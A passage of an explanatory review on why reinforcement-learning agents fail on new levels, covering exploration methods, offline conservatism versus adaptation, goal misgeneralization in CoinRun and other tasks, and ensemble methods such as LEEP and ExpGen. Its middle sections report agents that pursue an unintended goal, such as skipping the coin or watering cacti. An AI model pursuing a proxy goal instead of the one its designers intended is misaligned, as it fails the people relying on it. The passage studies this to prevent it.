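The epsilon-greedy agent did best with ε = 0.9, so even moving at random nine times out of ten didn't give it good enough estimates for the far corner. The other agent did best with c = 45. After 10,000 steps, this setting adds a bonus of 68 to an action tried 4 times and 7 to one tried 400 times. No return in this grid exceeds 2, so for most of training the agent picks the action it has tried least.

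Poor perception can't explain the failure, because every square has its own entries in the table, so the agent can't mistake one for another. The zookeeper's problem doesn't arise either, since one policy is optimal from both starts and the agent could have visited every square during training. The agent lacked knowledge it could have gained, because that knowledge wouldn't have improved its training score.

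The epsilon-greedy agent visited the far squares too rarely, and it also learned too little from the visits it made. The learning rate in this experiment shrinks as 0.05/√t, so a visit at step 10,000 moves an estimate only 0.05% of the way to its target. Each Q-learning update also carries the goal's value back only one square. Jiang and colleagues tested two methods that explore just as simply but learn from a whole episode at once. Both did better from the new start than epsilon-greedy Q-learning, though not as well as the agent guided by visit counts.

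The results were similar in a seven-by-seven grid where the agent started in the same place but gusts of wind blew it off course during the test. This is closer to a video game, where one mistake on a new level can take an agent into states that it avoided in its successful training runs.

### Separating missing knowledge from noise

Visit counts are of little use in Procgen, where the agent rarely sees exactly the same screen twice. Jiang and colleagues' method, EDE (exploration via distributional ensemble), uses an ensemble instead. The agent explores actions whose value it is uncertain about, but only if more data could reduce that uncertainty. Similar screens in different levels can lead to different returns for reasons the screen doesn't show, and more visits won't remove that variation.

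EDE uses five small networks that share one image-processing network. Each predicts a distribution of possible returns, in the form of 200 quantiles, instead of a single average. Let θ_ij be quantile j as predicted by network i. EDE then calculates

epistemic uncertainty = the average over j of the variance of θ_ij across networks,

noise = the variance across j of the networks' average prediction for each quantile.

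If two networks with two quantiles each both predict that the return is equally likely to be 0 or 10, they agree completely, so the epistemic uncertainty is 0 and the noise is 25. If one predicts exactly 4 and the other exactly 6, the epistemic uncertainty is 1 and the noise is 0. An agent that explored based on total uncertainty would keep returning to the first case, where it has nothing left to learn. EDE instead adds a bonus proportional to the square root of the epistemic uncertainty. It runs 64 copies of the game, and the weight on the bonus ranges from 0.5 in the least exploratory copy to 18 in the most.

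Separating epistemic uncertainty from total uncertainty made a large difference on Procgen. A DQN agent that explored according to total uncertainty did worse on new levels than ordinary DQN. QR-DQN, a version of DQN that predicts quantiles, improved when it explored according to epistemic uncertainty alone.

With the standard 200 training levels and 25 million steps, EDE's median score across games on new levels was almost three times that of QR-DQN. Its results varied greatly by game, as this selection from the 2023 paper shows.

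| Game | PPO, training levels | PPO, new levels | EDE, training levels | EDE, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigFish | 9.2 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 22.1 |
| StarPilot | 29.0 | 24.9 | 46.9 | 49.6 |
| Dodgeball | 5.3 | 1.6 | 15.9 | 13.3 |
| CoinRun | 9.4 | 8.6 | 6.6 | 6.7 |
| Maze | 9.1 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| Heist | 7.1 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.5 |
| Miner | 11.7 | 8.4 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

EDE scored higher than PPO on new levels in eight of the 16 games and lower in the other eight, though some of the differences are small. It hardly learned to play Miner. In Heist, it did as well as PPO on the training levels but solved only about 15% of new ones, roughly half the rate Keshari measured for random play. Jiang and colleagues attribute the poor results in Heist, Maze, Miner and Chaser to the long-range planning these games require, which remains difficult for agents that choose actions by estimated value.

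The successes don't show that wider coverage itself improved generalization. In BigFish, the gap between training and new levels was 5.5 for PPO and 5.4 for EDE, so EDE's improvement over PPO was about as large on training levels as on new ones. EDE may simply have learned the game faster because it explored better. Jiang and colleagues accept this as a second explanation, compatible with the one from the grid.

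They also tested whether DQN does badly because its input doesn't identify the level being played. Giving the network each training level's identification number didn't improve its training scores. This is evidence that the missing information doesn't hold DQN back during training, but it has little bearing on the epistemic POMDP, which concerns levels outside the training set.

EDE also did well in Crafter, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. After a million steps, EDE scored 11.7%, compared with 4.3% for Rainbow, the DQN variant it was built on, and 10.0% for DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game. Because its worlds are practically endless, Crafter has no separate held-out set and tests how quickly an agent learns across many environments.

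### Can exploration help in places the agent could never reach?

The agent in the five-by-five grid could have walked to the test start during training, but an agent in Procgen can't get from a training level to a new one. *Explore-Go* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason why exploration might help even when the agent can't reach the test levels during training.

One example is a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the center. Each of the four training tasks has its own starting position and background color. Along the best routes, the color alone determines the right move, so a network can solve all four tasks without using the agent's position. PPO learned the training tasks almost perfectly but often failed when the background had a new color. If the agent also trains on each color from the other arms of the cross, every color appears with every move, so color no longer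 determines the right one.

Explore-Go creates this variety by starting each training episode with a random number of exploratory steps. The main agent then takes over and learns from there. In the cross, with up to eight random moves, Explore-Go learned more slowly than PPO but reached similar training scores and did significantly better on new colors, averaged over 100 runs.

Results on Procgen were mixed. Random moves don't get far in these games, so Weltevrede and colleagues trained a second agent to seek out unfamiliar screens for up to 200 steps per episode. Over five runs per game, the main agent's test scores appeared better than PPO's in BigFish, Plunder and StarPilot, slightly worse in Chaser and Ninja, and not significantly different in the other 11 games. The second agent's steps counted toward the training budget, so the main agent had less data to learn from.

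In all three games where results improved, objects move by themselves, so an agent meets varied situations even if it barely moves. Weltevrede and colleagues suspect that their exploring agent found little new in the other games. If so, exploration there didn't provide the wider coverage that the experiment was meant to test.

### Learning from recordings

In offline reinforcement learning, whatever the recordings leave out stays unknown until someone puts the agent to use.

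An agent's mistakes tend to multiply in situations its training data did not cover. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a tutorial, explains this with an agent that copies recorded actions. Suppose it makes an error with probability 0.001 per step in familiar states, and an error takes it somewhere unfamiliar where it keeps going wrong. Over 100 steps, it acts wrongly for about 5 steps on average. If it had also trained on the states that its own errors lead to, it would average about 0.1 errors. In general, the loss can grow with the square of the episode's length without this extra training, but only in proportion to the length with it.

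The maximum in the Q-learning update causes an additional problem for agents that learn values. Suppose nine actions in some state never appear in the recordings. All are worth 0, and the network's estimates for them are drawn independently and uniformly from between −1 and 1. The estimates are right on average, but the highest of the nine averages 0.8. The update uses that highest estimate, so it carries the error into the values of earlier states. An agent that could act would try the overrated action, receive the lower reward and correct the estimate, but an agent learning only from recordings cannot do this.

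Most offline algorithms therefore discourage the agent from taking actions that the data don't cover, an approach called conservatism. One common version replaces the reward r with r − λU(s, a), where U measures how much an ensemble of models disagrees about action a in state s, and λ sets the size of the penalty. The strictest version chooses the policy that does best in the worst environment consistent with the data. The epistemic POMDP instead uses a policy's average performance over those environments.

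A large enough penalty stops the agent from chasing overestimated values, but it also makes the agent treat an untried action like one known to fail. In a December 2025 paper, Ni and colleagues illustrate this with a choice between two slot machines. The recordings contain only machine A, which pays 1 half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent plays A for all 100 rounds and earns about 50, even if B would have paid every time.

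The Bayesian agent, trained without a penalty, tries B and then sticks with whichever machine seems better. If it tries B for ten rounds, it loses 5 points on average when B never pays. When B pays 90% of the time, it earns about 90 points in total. The trained agents in the experiment showed this pattern, earning slightly less than the conservative agent when B was worse and much more when B was better.

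Curiosity has an advantage in this experiment because the agent loses at most one payout on a wrong try. If trying B could cause a large enough loss, the Bayes-optimal agent would also avoid B, as in the two-switch game with a high penalty. The two approaches lead to different choices when an unknown action has a good average outcome but a bad worst case.

### Adapting instead of avoiding

In their 2022 paper on offline learning, Ghosh and colleagues describe a driver whose recordings mostly cover main roads, with a few fast trips along a side street. Suppose the main road takes 30 minutes, and the side street takes 15 when it is clear, which is 80% of the time. A conservative driver takes the main road and needs 30 minutes. A driver who stays on the side street even when a jam makes the trip two hours averages 36 minutes. A driver who tries the side street and turns back if it is blocked,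 losing 10 minutes, averages 20 minutes.

An agent without memory cannot match one with memory, however cautious it is. Ghosh and colleagues prove this with an agent that starts in the middle of a corridor, n steps from each end, with an exit that is equally likely to be at either end. An agent with memory can walk to one end and then, if necessary, to the other, which takes 2n steps on average. A memoryless agent needs at least n²/2. For n = 20, that is 40 steps against at least 200. A penalty for uncertainty doesn't help the agent choose a direction, because the training data contain the same information about both.

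One algorithm trains an ensemble of value networks, each representing one hypothesis about the environment. The policy takes the current weight of each hypothesis as an extra input. After each step of a test episode, the algorithm lowers the weight of networks that predicted that step poorly, which changes how the agent behaves.

In the task with four doors and a photograph, this agent often escaped even when only one network in the ensemble had classified the photograph correctly. The conservative agent sometimes never tried a door. One network might give "right" a high value and another might give "up" a high value, while both gave staying put a moderate one. The disagreement lowered the scores of both useful moves, so the agent stayed put.

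Ghosh and colleagues also tested the algorithm on Procgen mazes. The recordings covered every location in each training maze, so the data lacked only the new mazes. The table shows the share of mazes solved, averaged over four runs.

| Agent | 200 training mazes: same mazes | 200 training mazes: new mazes | 1,000 training mazes: same mazes | 1,000 training mazes: new mazes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
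| Single value network | 96% | 24% | 93% | 75% |
| Conservative ensemble | 96% | 23% | 93% | 75% |
| Adaptive ensemble | 97% | 31% | 92% | 79% |

Even when the training data completely covered 200 mazes, the agents could not solve most new mazes, and conservative training made no difference. Adaptation improved results by eight points with 200 training mazes and by four with 1,000, but the four-point gain is no larger than the variation between runs. Training on 1,000 mazes instead of 200 helped far more than adaptation did. The adaptive agent had two value networks, so it could shift between only two hypotheses.

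The gains were also small on D4RL, a collection of recordings from simulated robots, where agents are tested in the same environment that produced the data. On a two-legged walker with medium-quality recordings, the adaptive agent scored 90.3 and a similar conservative method scored 87.9. On a one-legged hopper, it scored 98.5 and the conservative method 101.8. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that such recordings rarely leave an agent with several distinct strategies to choose between.

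### How much depends on the recordings

The 2025 study by Ni and colleagues is a larger test, with 33 sets of recordings. Their agent, NEUBAY, has a memory and trains in imagined episodes generated by 100 learned models of the environment. Each episode uses only one model, as in the epistemic POMDP, and there is no penalty for uncertainty.

The algorithm controls overestimation by simulating long stretches of an episode. The target for a value estimate is the sum of the simulated rewards over H steps plus γ^H times the estimated value of the final state. With γ = 0.99, that final estimate is multiplied by 0.99 after one step but by less than 0.08 after 256 steps. A simulated episode stops when the models' predictions differ more than they do anywhere in the recordings. When Ni and colleagues stopped episodes much earlier, the average score on 12 D4RL datasets fell from 80.1 to 22.5, and the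 value estimates became far too high.

NEUBAY set new records on 7 of the 33 datasets, 3 of them by a statistically significant margin, but the conservative methods still scored higher on average. The best of them scored 83.6 on the 12 D4RL datasets. On a group of maze tasks for a four-legged robot, NEUBAY scored 28.8, while the best conservative method that also learns a model scored 64.9.

NEUBAY's results differed clearly by type of recording. It was among the best methods on 5 of 11 low-quality datasets and on 5 of 7 datasets with better behavior and moderately wide coverage, but on only 3 of 15 datasets with decent behavior and little variety. Narrow recordings teach the models little about anything outside the recorded routes, and the quality of the Bayesian calculation depends on those models.

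Ni and colleagues also added penalties to NEUBAY itself, which is fairer than comparing unrelated algorithms. On the 12 D4RL datasets, a small penalty hardly changed the average score, and the largest reduced it to 57.4. But on one hopper dataset, the right penalty nearly doubled the score, from 54.2 to 105.8. Removing the agent's memory lowered the average to 75.8 on D4RL but raised it from 64.7 to 66.8 on NeoRL, a similar benchmark with narrower recordings. Memory should have helped on both benchmarks if adapting during the episode were the main source of NEUBAY's success.

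### Offline agents in new environments

Most offline benchmarks test an agent in the environment that produced its recordings, so they measure gaps in coverage but not transfer to new levels. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025) reports results on held-out levels for seven Procgen games. Behavioral cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, scored 5.3 in CoinRun, 4.0 in Maze, 2.1 in Heist and 4.7 in Miner. The PPO agents of Zisselman and colleagues, which could explore their training levels, did better in all four games. The comparison is rough because the training data differ, but the cloned agent's Maze and Heist scores are below what an agent can score without image input.

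In all seven games, the method proposed in *Imagined Autocurricula* did better than the offline algorithms it was compared with. It learns a model of the games from the recordings and trains the agent on episodes generated by that model, concentrating on the most informative ones. Like NEUBAY, it lets the agent practice situations that the recordings don't contain.

*From Static Policies to Adaptive Priors in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Ni, Jain and colleagues, 2026) names only two notable benchmarks that test offline agents under changed conditions. One, from *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Mediratta and colleagues), uses Procgen and a simulated shopping site where the written instructions change.

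### Is caution the right default?

In that position paper, Ni and colleagues argue that conservatism is the wrong starting point for an agent that will keep learning or adapting after deployment. Conservative training can push the probability of an action missing from the training data close to zero. The agent then almost never takes that action, so it can't discover that the action works. Ni and colleagues want offline training to preserve such actions as options and to teach the agent to correct itself when one fails.

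Defenders of conservatism argue that overestimated values can ruin an agent trained offline, and that penalties are a tested way to prevent this. They also argue that in high-stakes uses, a single bad experiment may do more harm than many good ones could offset. Ni and colleagues accept that some conservatism may still be necessary. Their answer to overestimation is NEUBAY's long imagined episodes, although those worked poorly on most of the narrow datasets. Others object that adaptation can wait until the agent is in use and can learn online. Ni and colleagues reply that this works when practice is plentiful, but that an agent with little opportunity to practice may never recover the options that its offline training removed.

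Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Ni and colleagues propose scoring an agent on its total return over several test episodes, with memory carried between them. This measure rewards early experiments more, and penalizes conservatism more, than the single-episode measure of the epistemic POMDP.

Published scores also overstate how well both approaches would perform when the agent can't be tested in the real environment first. The 2025 study tuned NEUBAY's settings separately for each dataset by running the agent in that environment. This is common practice in the field, including for the conservative methods NEUBAY was compared with. A hospital that learns from old records because it can't experiment on patients would have to choose the size of the penalty without such a test.

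## What happens when training does not settle which goal is rewarded?

Better exploration and broader recordings help when the training environments contain the missing information. But if the training levels fit more than one goal, an agent can learn everything possible from them and still be unable to tell which goal was rewarded.

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated this with CoinRun, a Procgen game in which the player starts at the left, avoids monsters and obstacles, and earns a reward for touching a coin at the far right. During training, the coin is always at the end of the level, so the agent's experience is equally consistent with a reward for touching the coin and a reward for reaching the end. The researchers trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then moved the coin to random, reachable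 places. The agents still dodged the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level, collecting it only when it was in their way. Researchers now call this failure goal misgeneralization, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin placed at random in 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the training levels. The larger this share, the less often the agents skipped the coin and ran to the end. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) reports that 2% was enough to prevent the failure.

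Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the original *CoinRun* training and tested the agent on 50,000 levels with moved coins. It got the coin in 59.1% of them, only slightly more than the 55.5% for a program that moves and jumps to the right at random without using the screen.

Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, replicated the failure with a different algorithm and an agent with recurrent memory. When they made the coin invisible, the agent's score on levels with moved coins hardly changed, so it had probably been collecting those coins by accident. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was, including near the start.

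### Why more levels of the same kind don't help

Let C be the hypothesis that the coin earns the reward and E the hypothesis that reaching the end does. After training evidence D, Bayes' rule gives

P(C|D)/P(E|D) = P(D|C)/P(D|E) × P(C)/P(E).

In ordinary CoinRun levels, the coin hypothesis (C) and the end-of-level hypothesis (E) predict the same rewards, so the likelihood ratio for the training data, P(D|C)/P(D|E), is 1. Training therefore leaves the odds between them unchanged, whether the agent has played 200 levels or 100 million. Shah and colleagues had about 100 million levels available for training, and their agent still ignored the coin when it was moved. An agent can learn something about mazes from a new maze layout, but another CoinRun level with the coin at the end gives it no evidence about which goal is right.

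Koch and colleagues point out that more training levels can even make the failure possible, because an agent that has only memorized the levels it trained on lacks the skill to pursue any goal in a new one.

### Which goal does the agent learn?

When training doesn't distinguish between two goals, which one the agent pursues depends on the network and the training algorithm. Koch and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow gem in a maze, then offered it a yellow star and a red gem. It nearly always went to the star, so color mattered more than shape. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 PPO agents to reach objects such as a red cross, with a new maze in every episode, and tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects. But shape generally influenced these agents' choices more than color did. Together, these results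 suggest that neither preference is a general rule.

The agents' choices were largely predictable. Brown and Young used three quarters of the object pairs to score each object for each agent, and these scores predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 90% of the remaining pairs. Agents trained first on one goal and then on another also kept some of their preference for the first.

Different parts of one agent can learn different goals. A PPO agent has a policy and a critic, which is a separate estimate of future reward. In the CoinRun agent, the policy had apparently learned to move right and the critic to value the wall at the end of the level. The critic's estimates were highest near that wall, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When Koch and colleagues let the agent pass through the wall, it kept running right in all 114 cases.

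Dorn and colleagues (2023), in *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning*, found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of the possible goals, often for no apparent reason. Hedging, however, would mean trying to satisfy both goals in the same level where the agent can, so an agent that pursues one goal in some levels and another in others is not hedging.

### Is the reward function a hidden fact?

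The epistemic POMDP allows for uncertainty about the goal, because each possible environment M includes a reward function. But if the test levels come from the same generator as the training levels, not knowing the goal does no harm, because running to the end earns the full reward under both hypotheses. The agent loses reward only if someone changes the generator. To avoid this, a Bayesian agent would have to consider it possible in advance both that the coin is the real goal and that it might be somewhere other than the end of the level.

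Given such a prior, hedging can be worthwhile even if the coin is unlikely to be the goal. Suppose an agent would otherwise miss the coin, and fetching it on the way to the end takes 20 extra steps. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Koch and colleagues used, the delay lowers the value of reaching the end by 2%. Suppose also that taking the coin doesn't end the level when the end is the real goal. The agent should then fetch the coin whenever the probability that the coin is the goal exceeds about 2%. If the detour also carries a 10% risk of death, the threshold rises to about 12%. An agent whose prior gives the coin no weight will never make the detour to get it. Shah and colleagues raise this as a general problem with averaging over possible goals, since the result can depend heavily on the prior.

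An agent with memory could also correct itself during the episode. In training, the level always ended when the agent reached the right-hand wall. If the level continues after that, the wall was not the goal, and the agent could turn back. Armstrong and colleagues show their standard agent instead jumping against the wall, with the coin visible behind the agent. As in the clothing task, training never rewarded a second attempt.

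Shah and colleagues describe an agent that ignored even clearer evidence. It had to visit colored spheres in an unknown order, and during training it could follow a partner that knew the order. When the researchers substituted a partner that used a wrong order, the agent kept following it and did far worse than random play, even though it received its past rewards as an input and so had the information it needed to stop.

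### Can an agent work out the alternative goal?

Armstrong and colleagues tried to correct the CoinRun agent without giving it any rewards from levels where the coin had been moved. Their method, a proprietary algorithm called ACE, collected images from the first 50 steps of 50 such levels. It compared these images with the training data to produce two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to reaching the end of the level and getting the coin.

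One version of the agent maximized the average of the two candidate rewards, which is optimal in the epistemic POMDP if both goals are equally likely and the agent can't observe its rewards. It got the coin in 65.4% of test levels. In another version, a person chose the right goal after looking at one example image for each candidate, and the agent then trained on the changed levels for 100,000 steps. This version got the coin in 71.7% of test levels.

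The apparent size of these improvements depends on the baseline. Armstrong and colleagues subtract the 55.5% success rate of a program that moved right at random. This leaves 3.6 percentage points for the standard agent and 16.2 for the best ACE agent, which they call a more than fourfold improvement. Without the subtraction, the success rate rose by about a fifth, and the share of missed coins fell from 41% to 28%. Their score for the standard agent also differs considerably from Koch and colleagues' score. One of the earlier study's authors told them that it had used a different baseline, but that Armstrong and colleagues' scoring method was reasonable.

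The field has no agreed standard for this. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that the later version of the Koch paper defines goal misgeneralization partly by low reward, without formally defining "low". The invisible-coin test is a better baseline for whether an agent seeks the coin, because it compares the agent with itself. By that measure, the standard agent's 3.6 points may reflect only skill at avoiding monsters. Its coin-seeking would then be close to zero, and a ratio to it would mean little. The gain of 12.6 points over the standard agent doesn't depend on the baseline, although some of it could come from the extra practice.

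### Asking for help

An agent that recognized its own uncertainty could ask someone what to do. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested this with a CoinRun agent trained on ordinary levels. In levels where the coin had been moved, the agent could hand control for single steps to a second agent trained on such levels. In one set of tests, it asked for help when the uncertainty in its action probabilities exceeded a threshold set from the training levels.

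The expert's help improved the scores, but the agent usually asked for it only after reaching the right-hand wall, and rarely when it came across the coin. Asking at random moments worked significantly better, probably because the expert then took over earlier in the level. Using a detector for unusual observations to decide when to ask did no better than asking at random.

To find out what information was missing, the researchers trained two programs on the changed levels to decide when to call the expert. The one that received the screen image called the expert in 11.4% of steps when the coin was visible and never when it wasn't. The other, which received only the agent's internal features, called the expert in 6.1% of steps when the coin was visible and 13.4% when it wasn't, and tended to do so near ledges. Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's features probably don't represent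 the coin. If so, no measure of uncertainty computed from those features could identify the coin as a possible goal.

### Finding the levels that separate the goals

Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead look for training levels where the two goals require different behavior. Suppose such levels make up a share α of the training levels, and returns lie between 0 and 1. An agent that pursues the wrong goal perfectly loses at most 1 in each of those levels and nothing in the others, so its average training return is at most α below the best possible. Training that stops within ε of the best return can therefore produce an agent with the wrong goal if α is no larger than ε.

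This explains why a few informative levels may not be enough for a standard algorithm. A Bayesian agent would rule out hypothesis E after seeing one rewarded coin in the middle of a level. PPO averages over thousands of levels, so a policy that ignores that coin loses almost no average reward.

The proposed remedy is to train against an adversary that chooses the levels. The adversary looks for levels with high regret, which is the best possible return in a level minus the agent's own return. If the agent ignores the goal, the adversary can keep choosing levels where doing so lowers its return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret is also within ε of the best return on any distribution over the levels available to the adversary.

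This was tested in three small maze games. In one, a mouse had to find cheese that was usually in the top left corner. Ordinary training produced agents that went to the corner unless about 10% of the levels had the cheese elsewhere. With all the regret-based methods, 1% was enough for agents to learn to find the cheese. The most flexible of these methods, when given the exact best return for each level, remained robust in all three games even when only one level in 100,000 distinguished the two goals. But in a game with keys and chests, the same method did worse than ordinary training when it had to estimate the best return from the agent's own attempts.

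If no training level separates the goals, an adversary that can only replay levels cannot find one that does. Training with an adversary that could edit levels to separate the goals still avoided the failure. This requires a simulator that can make the right edits and a reward function that remains correct in the edited levels. When both are available, the method removes the ambiguity during training, so the agent doesn't have to handle it at test time.

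### Rewards the agent never observes

An agent may encounter a situation repeatedly without ever observing its reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (Mohammedalamen and Bowling, 2026) studies a simulated robot that waters plants in a room but observes its rewards only in the left half. The robot earns 1 for watering a dry plant and loses 1 for watering a wet one. A neural network learns to predict rewards from those observed in the left half, and the robot uses its predictions throughout the room.

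This worked well when both halves contained the same kind of plant. The researchers then put cacti in the right half only, with a penalty of 1 for watering them. The robot watered the cacti about as often as the plants, although they looked different to it. Mohammedalamen and Bowling call such errors overgeneralization and measure them by the ratio

mean squared reward error where rewards are unobserved / mean squared reward error where they are observed.

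The ratio was 1.004 without cacti and over 2 billion with them. The second figure exaggerates the problem, because predicting +1 instead of −1 gives a squared error of only 4. The ratio is so large mainly because the network's error in the left half was almost zero.

This is a cleaner case of hidden reward than CoinRun, since the robot encounters the cacti throughout training and the environment stays the same afterwards. To make the robot more cautious, the researchers trained 500 reward networks on a version of the room with both plants and cacti in the left half and some unfamiliar plants in the right. The algorithm repeatedly drew ten of the networks and improved the policy's return under the five that gave it the lowest return, or under only the lowest one.

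With a single reward network, the robot watered one unfamiliar type of plant 4.0 times per episode, though the number varied widely between runs. Both cautious policies reduced this to about 0.8 times, while watering ordinary plants 16% to 30% more often. Some of the improvement may come from using many networks, since a group often predicts more accurately than a single network. Considering only the worst network instead of the worst five made little difference for that type.

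The networks could disagree about unfamiliar plants partly because they had learned that some plants should be watered and others shouldn't. In the earlier room, every dry plant with an observed reward was worth watering, so all 500 networks might have made the same prediction for a cactus there. A policy based on their disagreement would then have watered the cactus too.

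## Do agents built to account for the uncertainty do better?

If standard agents fail on new levels because they commit to a guess, an agent with the same knowledge should do better when it responds to its own uncertainty. Researchers showed this in the clothing task with recovery rules they programmed by hand. Two algorithms apply the idea to Procgen, a harder test. LEEP (linked ensembles for the epistemic POMDP), which Ghosh and colleagues proposed in the same 2021 paper as their theory, accounts for uncertainty during training. ExpGen (explore to generalize), which Zisselman and colleagues proposed in 2023, trains reward-seeking agents in the ordinary way and changes what happens at test time when they disagree.

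### How LEEP works

LEEP uses four random samples in place of the full posterior. The algorithm makes each sample by drawing 200 times, with replacement, from the 200 training levels, so a sample contains about 127 different levels, some of them more than once. It then trains four policies with PPO, one on each sample.

LEEP also has a combined policy, which acts at test time. It gives each action the highest probability that any of the four members gives it, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This keeps any action that at least one member favors. Suppose three members go left with probability 90% and the fourth goes right with probability 90%. The highest probability is 90% for both directions, so the combined policy goes each way half the time. An average of the four would go right only 30% of the time.

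During training, each member pays a penalty for departing from the combined policy π. The penalty is a weight α times the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(π_i ‖ π) = Σ π_i(a) ln(π_i(a)/π(a)),

which is 0 if the two policies give every action the same probability and grows as they move apart.

Unlike blending finished policies, this penalty can lead policies to choose an action that is optimal in none of their training worlds. In the two-switch game, suppose one policy trains in world A and the other in world B. If each uses the switch that is rewarded in its own world, both earn 10, but the combined policy picks either switch with equal probability, and D is ln 2 for each member. In the theoretical version of LEEP, which penalizes √D, the pair's total score is 10 − 1.67α. If both policies stay, they earn 0 and incur no penalty. Staying therefore scores higher than specializing once α exceeds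 about 6.

The four samples are a crude posterior, though. They contain only training levels, and a policy that has memorized all 200 is optimal in every sample. If training could find the exact optimum, LEEP's objective would favor caution on new levels no more than PPO's does, so any benefit must come from how the members learn. Over a third of the levels are missing from each policy's training set. When another member plays one of those levels, the policy responds as it would to a new level. The penalty then discourages moves that only a policy that had memorized the level would favor. Ghosh and colleagues say the design aims to prevent this kind of overfitting.

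### What the performance bound guarantees

LEEP's penalty comes from a lower bound on the combined policy's return. Let J_i(π_i) be member i's return in its own sample world, n the number of members and r_max the largest possible reward per step. Then the average return of π over the n worlds is at least

(1/n) Σ J_i(π_i) − (√2 r_max/(1 − γ)²) × (1/n) Σ E[√D(π_i ‖ π)],

where the expectation is over the states that member i visits. In words, the combined policy does well if every member does well in its own world and one policy can imitate them all. Ghosh and colleagues also prove that if α is large enough, the members that jointly maximize return minus penalty yield the best memoryless policy for these n worlds.

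The bound is a reason to penalize disagreement, but it is far too loose to predict a score. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, no return can exceed 100. If √D averages just 0.01, the second term is 141, so the bound guarantees nothing. For comparison, √D is about 0.6 between a policy that goes left 90% of the time and one that goes left or right with equal probability. Under the same assumptions, the optimality theorem would require a weight α of more than 3,500 for four members. Ghosh and colleagues used α = 1, which they chose by trying four values on Maze, and they penalized D instead of its square root, so the theorem does not cover their experiments.

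### LEEP's results in four games

Ghosh and colleagues chose Maze, Heist, BigFish and Dodgeball because earlier work had found large generalization gaps there. They trained agents on 200 levels for 50 million steps, with five runs per game. LEEP clearly beat PPO on new levels in Maze, Heist and Dodgeball. In BigFish it matched PPO's return and varied less between runs. LEEP's generalization gap was smaller than PPO's in all four games, and its training return was at least as high, so the smaller gap didn't come from playing worse on familiar levels. With only 50 Maze levels, PPO ended up performing worse than an untrained network, while LEEP avoided this decline.

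In the comparison, LEEP's four policies together used the same number of environment steps as PPO, so each policy collected a quarter as much experience as PPO did.

Three comparisons on Maze and Heist help explain LEEP's gain. An ensemble of policies without the penalty did better than PPO but worse than LEEP, so part of the benefit comes from having several policies. LEEP with an average instead of the maximum also did worse on new levels. Distral, a method for learning many tasks at once, also trains several policies and penalizes disagreement between them. It sped up learning on the training levels but didn't improve generalization as LEEP did.

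*How Ensembles of Distilled Policies Improve Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning* (Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues, 2025) offers a different reason why ensembles help. The method trains several new networks to copy one trained agent's behavior, which is called distillation, and then averages the copies. Because the copies imitate the same teacher, they don't represent different hypotheses about the world, and the agent does nothing special when they disagree. In one task, a simulated arm reaches for a goal, with the shoulder at four angles in training and any angle in the test. One copy scored 0.78 in the test, the average of ten scored 0.86, and the average of a hundred scored 0.98. All three scored 1.17 in training. In a grid world with four rooms, an ensemble of ten copies trained on varied data did significantly better than the teacher.

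Weltevrede and colleagues explain this by symmetry. Each network extrapolates in its own arbitrary way to angles it hasn't encountered, and averaging cancels some of the errors. This improves the agent's perception without requiring it to hedge or explore. Some of LEEP's gain may have the same source. But canceling errors doesn't seem to explain all of that gain, because averaging did worse than taking the maximum, which makes the policy more random wherever members disagree. In the arm task, adding training data also helped more than adding networks, and a single network scored 1.11 after training at eight angles.

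### Exploring when the policies disagree

LEEP's combined policy has no memory, so it acts more randomly when the policies it combines disagree. ExpGen instead switches to a policy trained to explore.

It starts with ten ordinary PPO policies, trained separately on the game's reward. An eleventh policy ignores that reward. At each step it earns

ln(distance between the current screen and the second most similar earlier screen),

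where the earlier screens come from the same episode and the algorithm shrinks all of them to 21 by 21 pixels before comparing them. The policy therefore earns more by reaching places that look unlike those it has already visited, and it has a recurrent memory to keep track of them. In Maze, it learns to walk through every corridor.

At test time, the ten reward-seeking policies each choose an action. If at least k of them choose the same one, the agent takes it. If not, the exploring policy takes over for a random number of steps. The random length prevents a loop in which the exploring policy moves the agent one square forward and then at least k of the ten policies choose to move it back.

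The method depends on exploration transferring to new levels better than reward-seeking does. Zisselman and colleagues measure the generalization gap as a share of the training score. With 200 Maze levels, the gap was 1.7% for the policy trained to explore and 38.8% for the one trained on the game's reward. The gaps were 8.5% and 27.5% in Jumper, and 4.3% and 13.1% in Miner. The exploring policy had the smaller gap in all 16 games except Ninja.

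The 1.7% is at the favorable end of the results. In Maze, the gap ranged from 7.7% to 19.7% depending on which earlier screen the reward used, with 7.7% at the setting chosen for ExpGen. A small gap could also mean that the explorer is equally poor on both sets of levels. That isn't the case in Maze, where the explorer with memory earned over 90% of the exploration reward of a programmed wall-follower.

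Zisselman and colleagues suggest that exploration is harder to memorize than finding the cheese. Each maze has one correct route to the cheese, which the agent can memorize, but the instruction to go where it hasn't been is the same in every maze.

### Scores for PPO, LEEP and ExpGen

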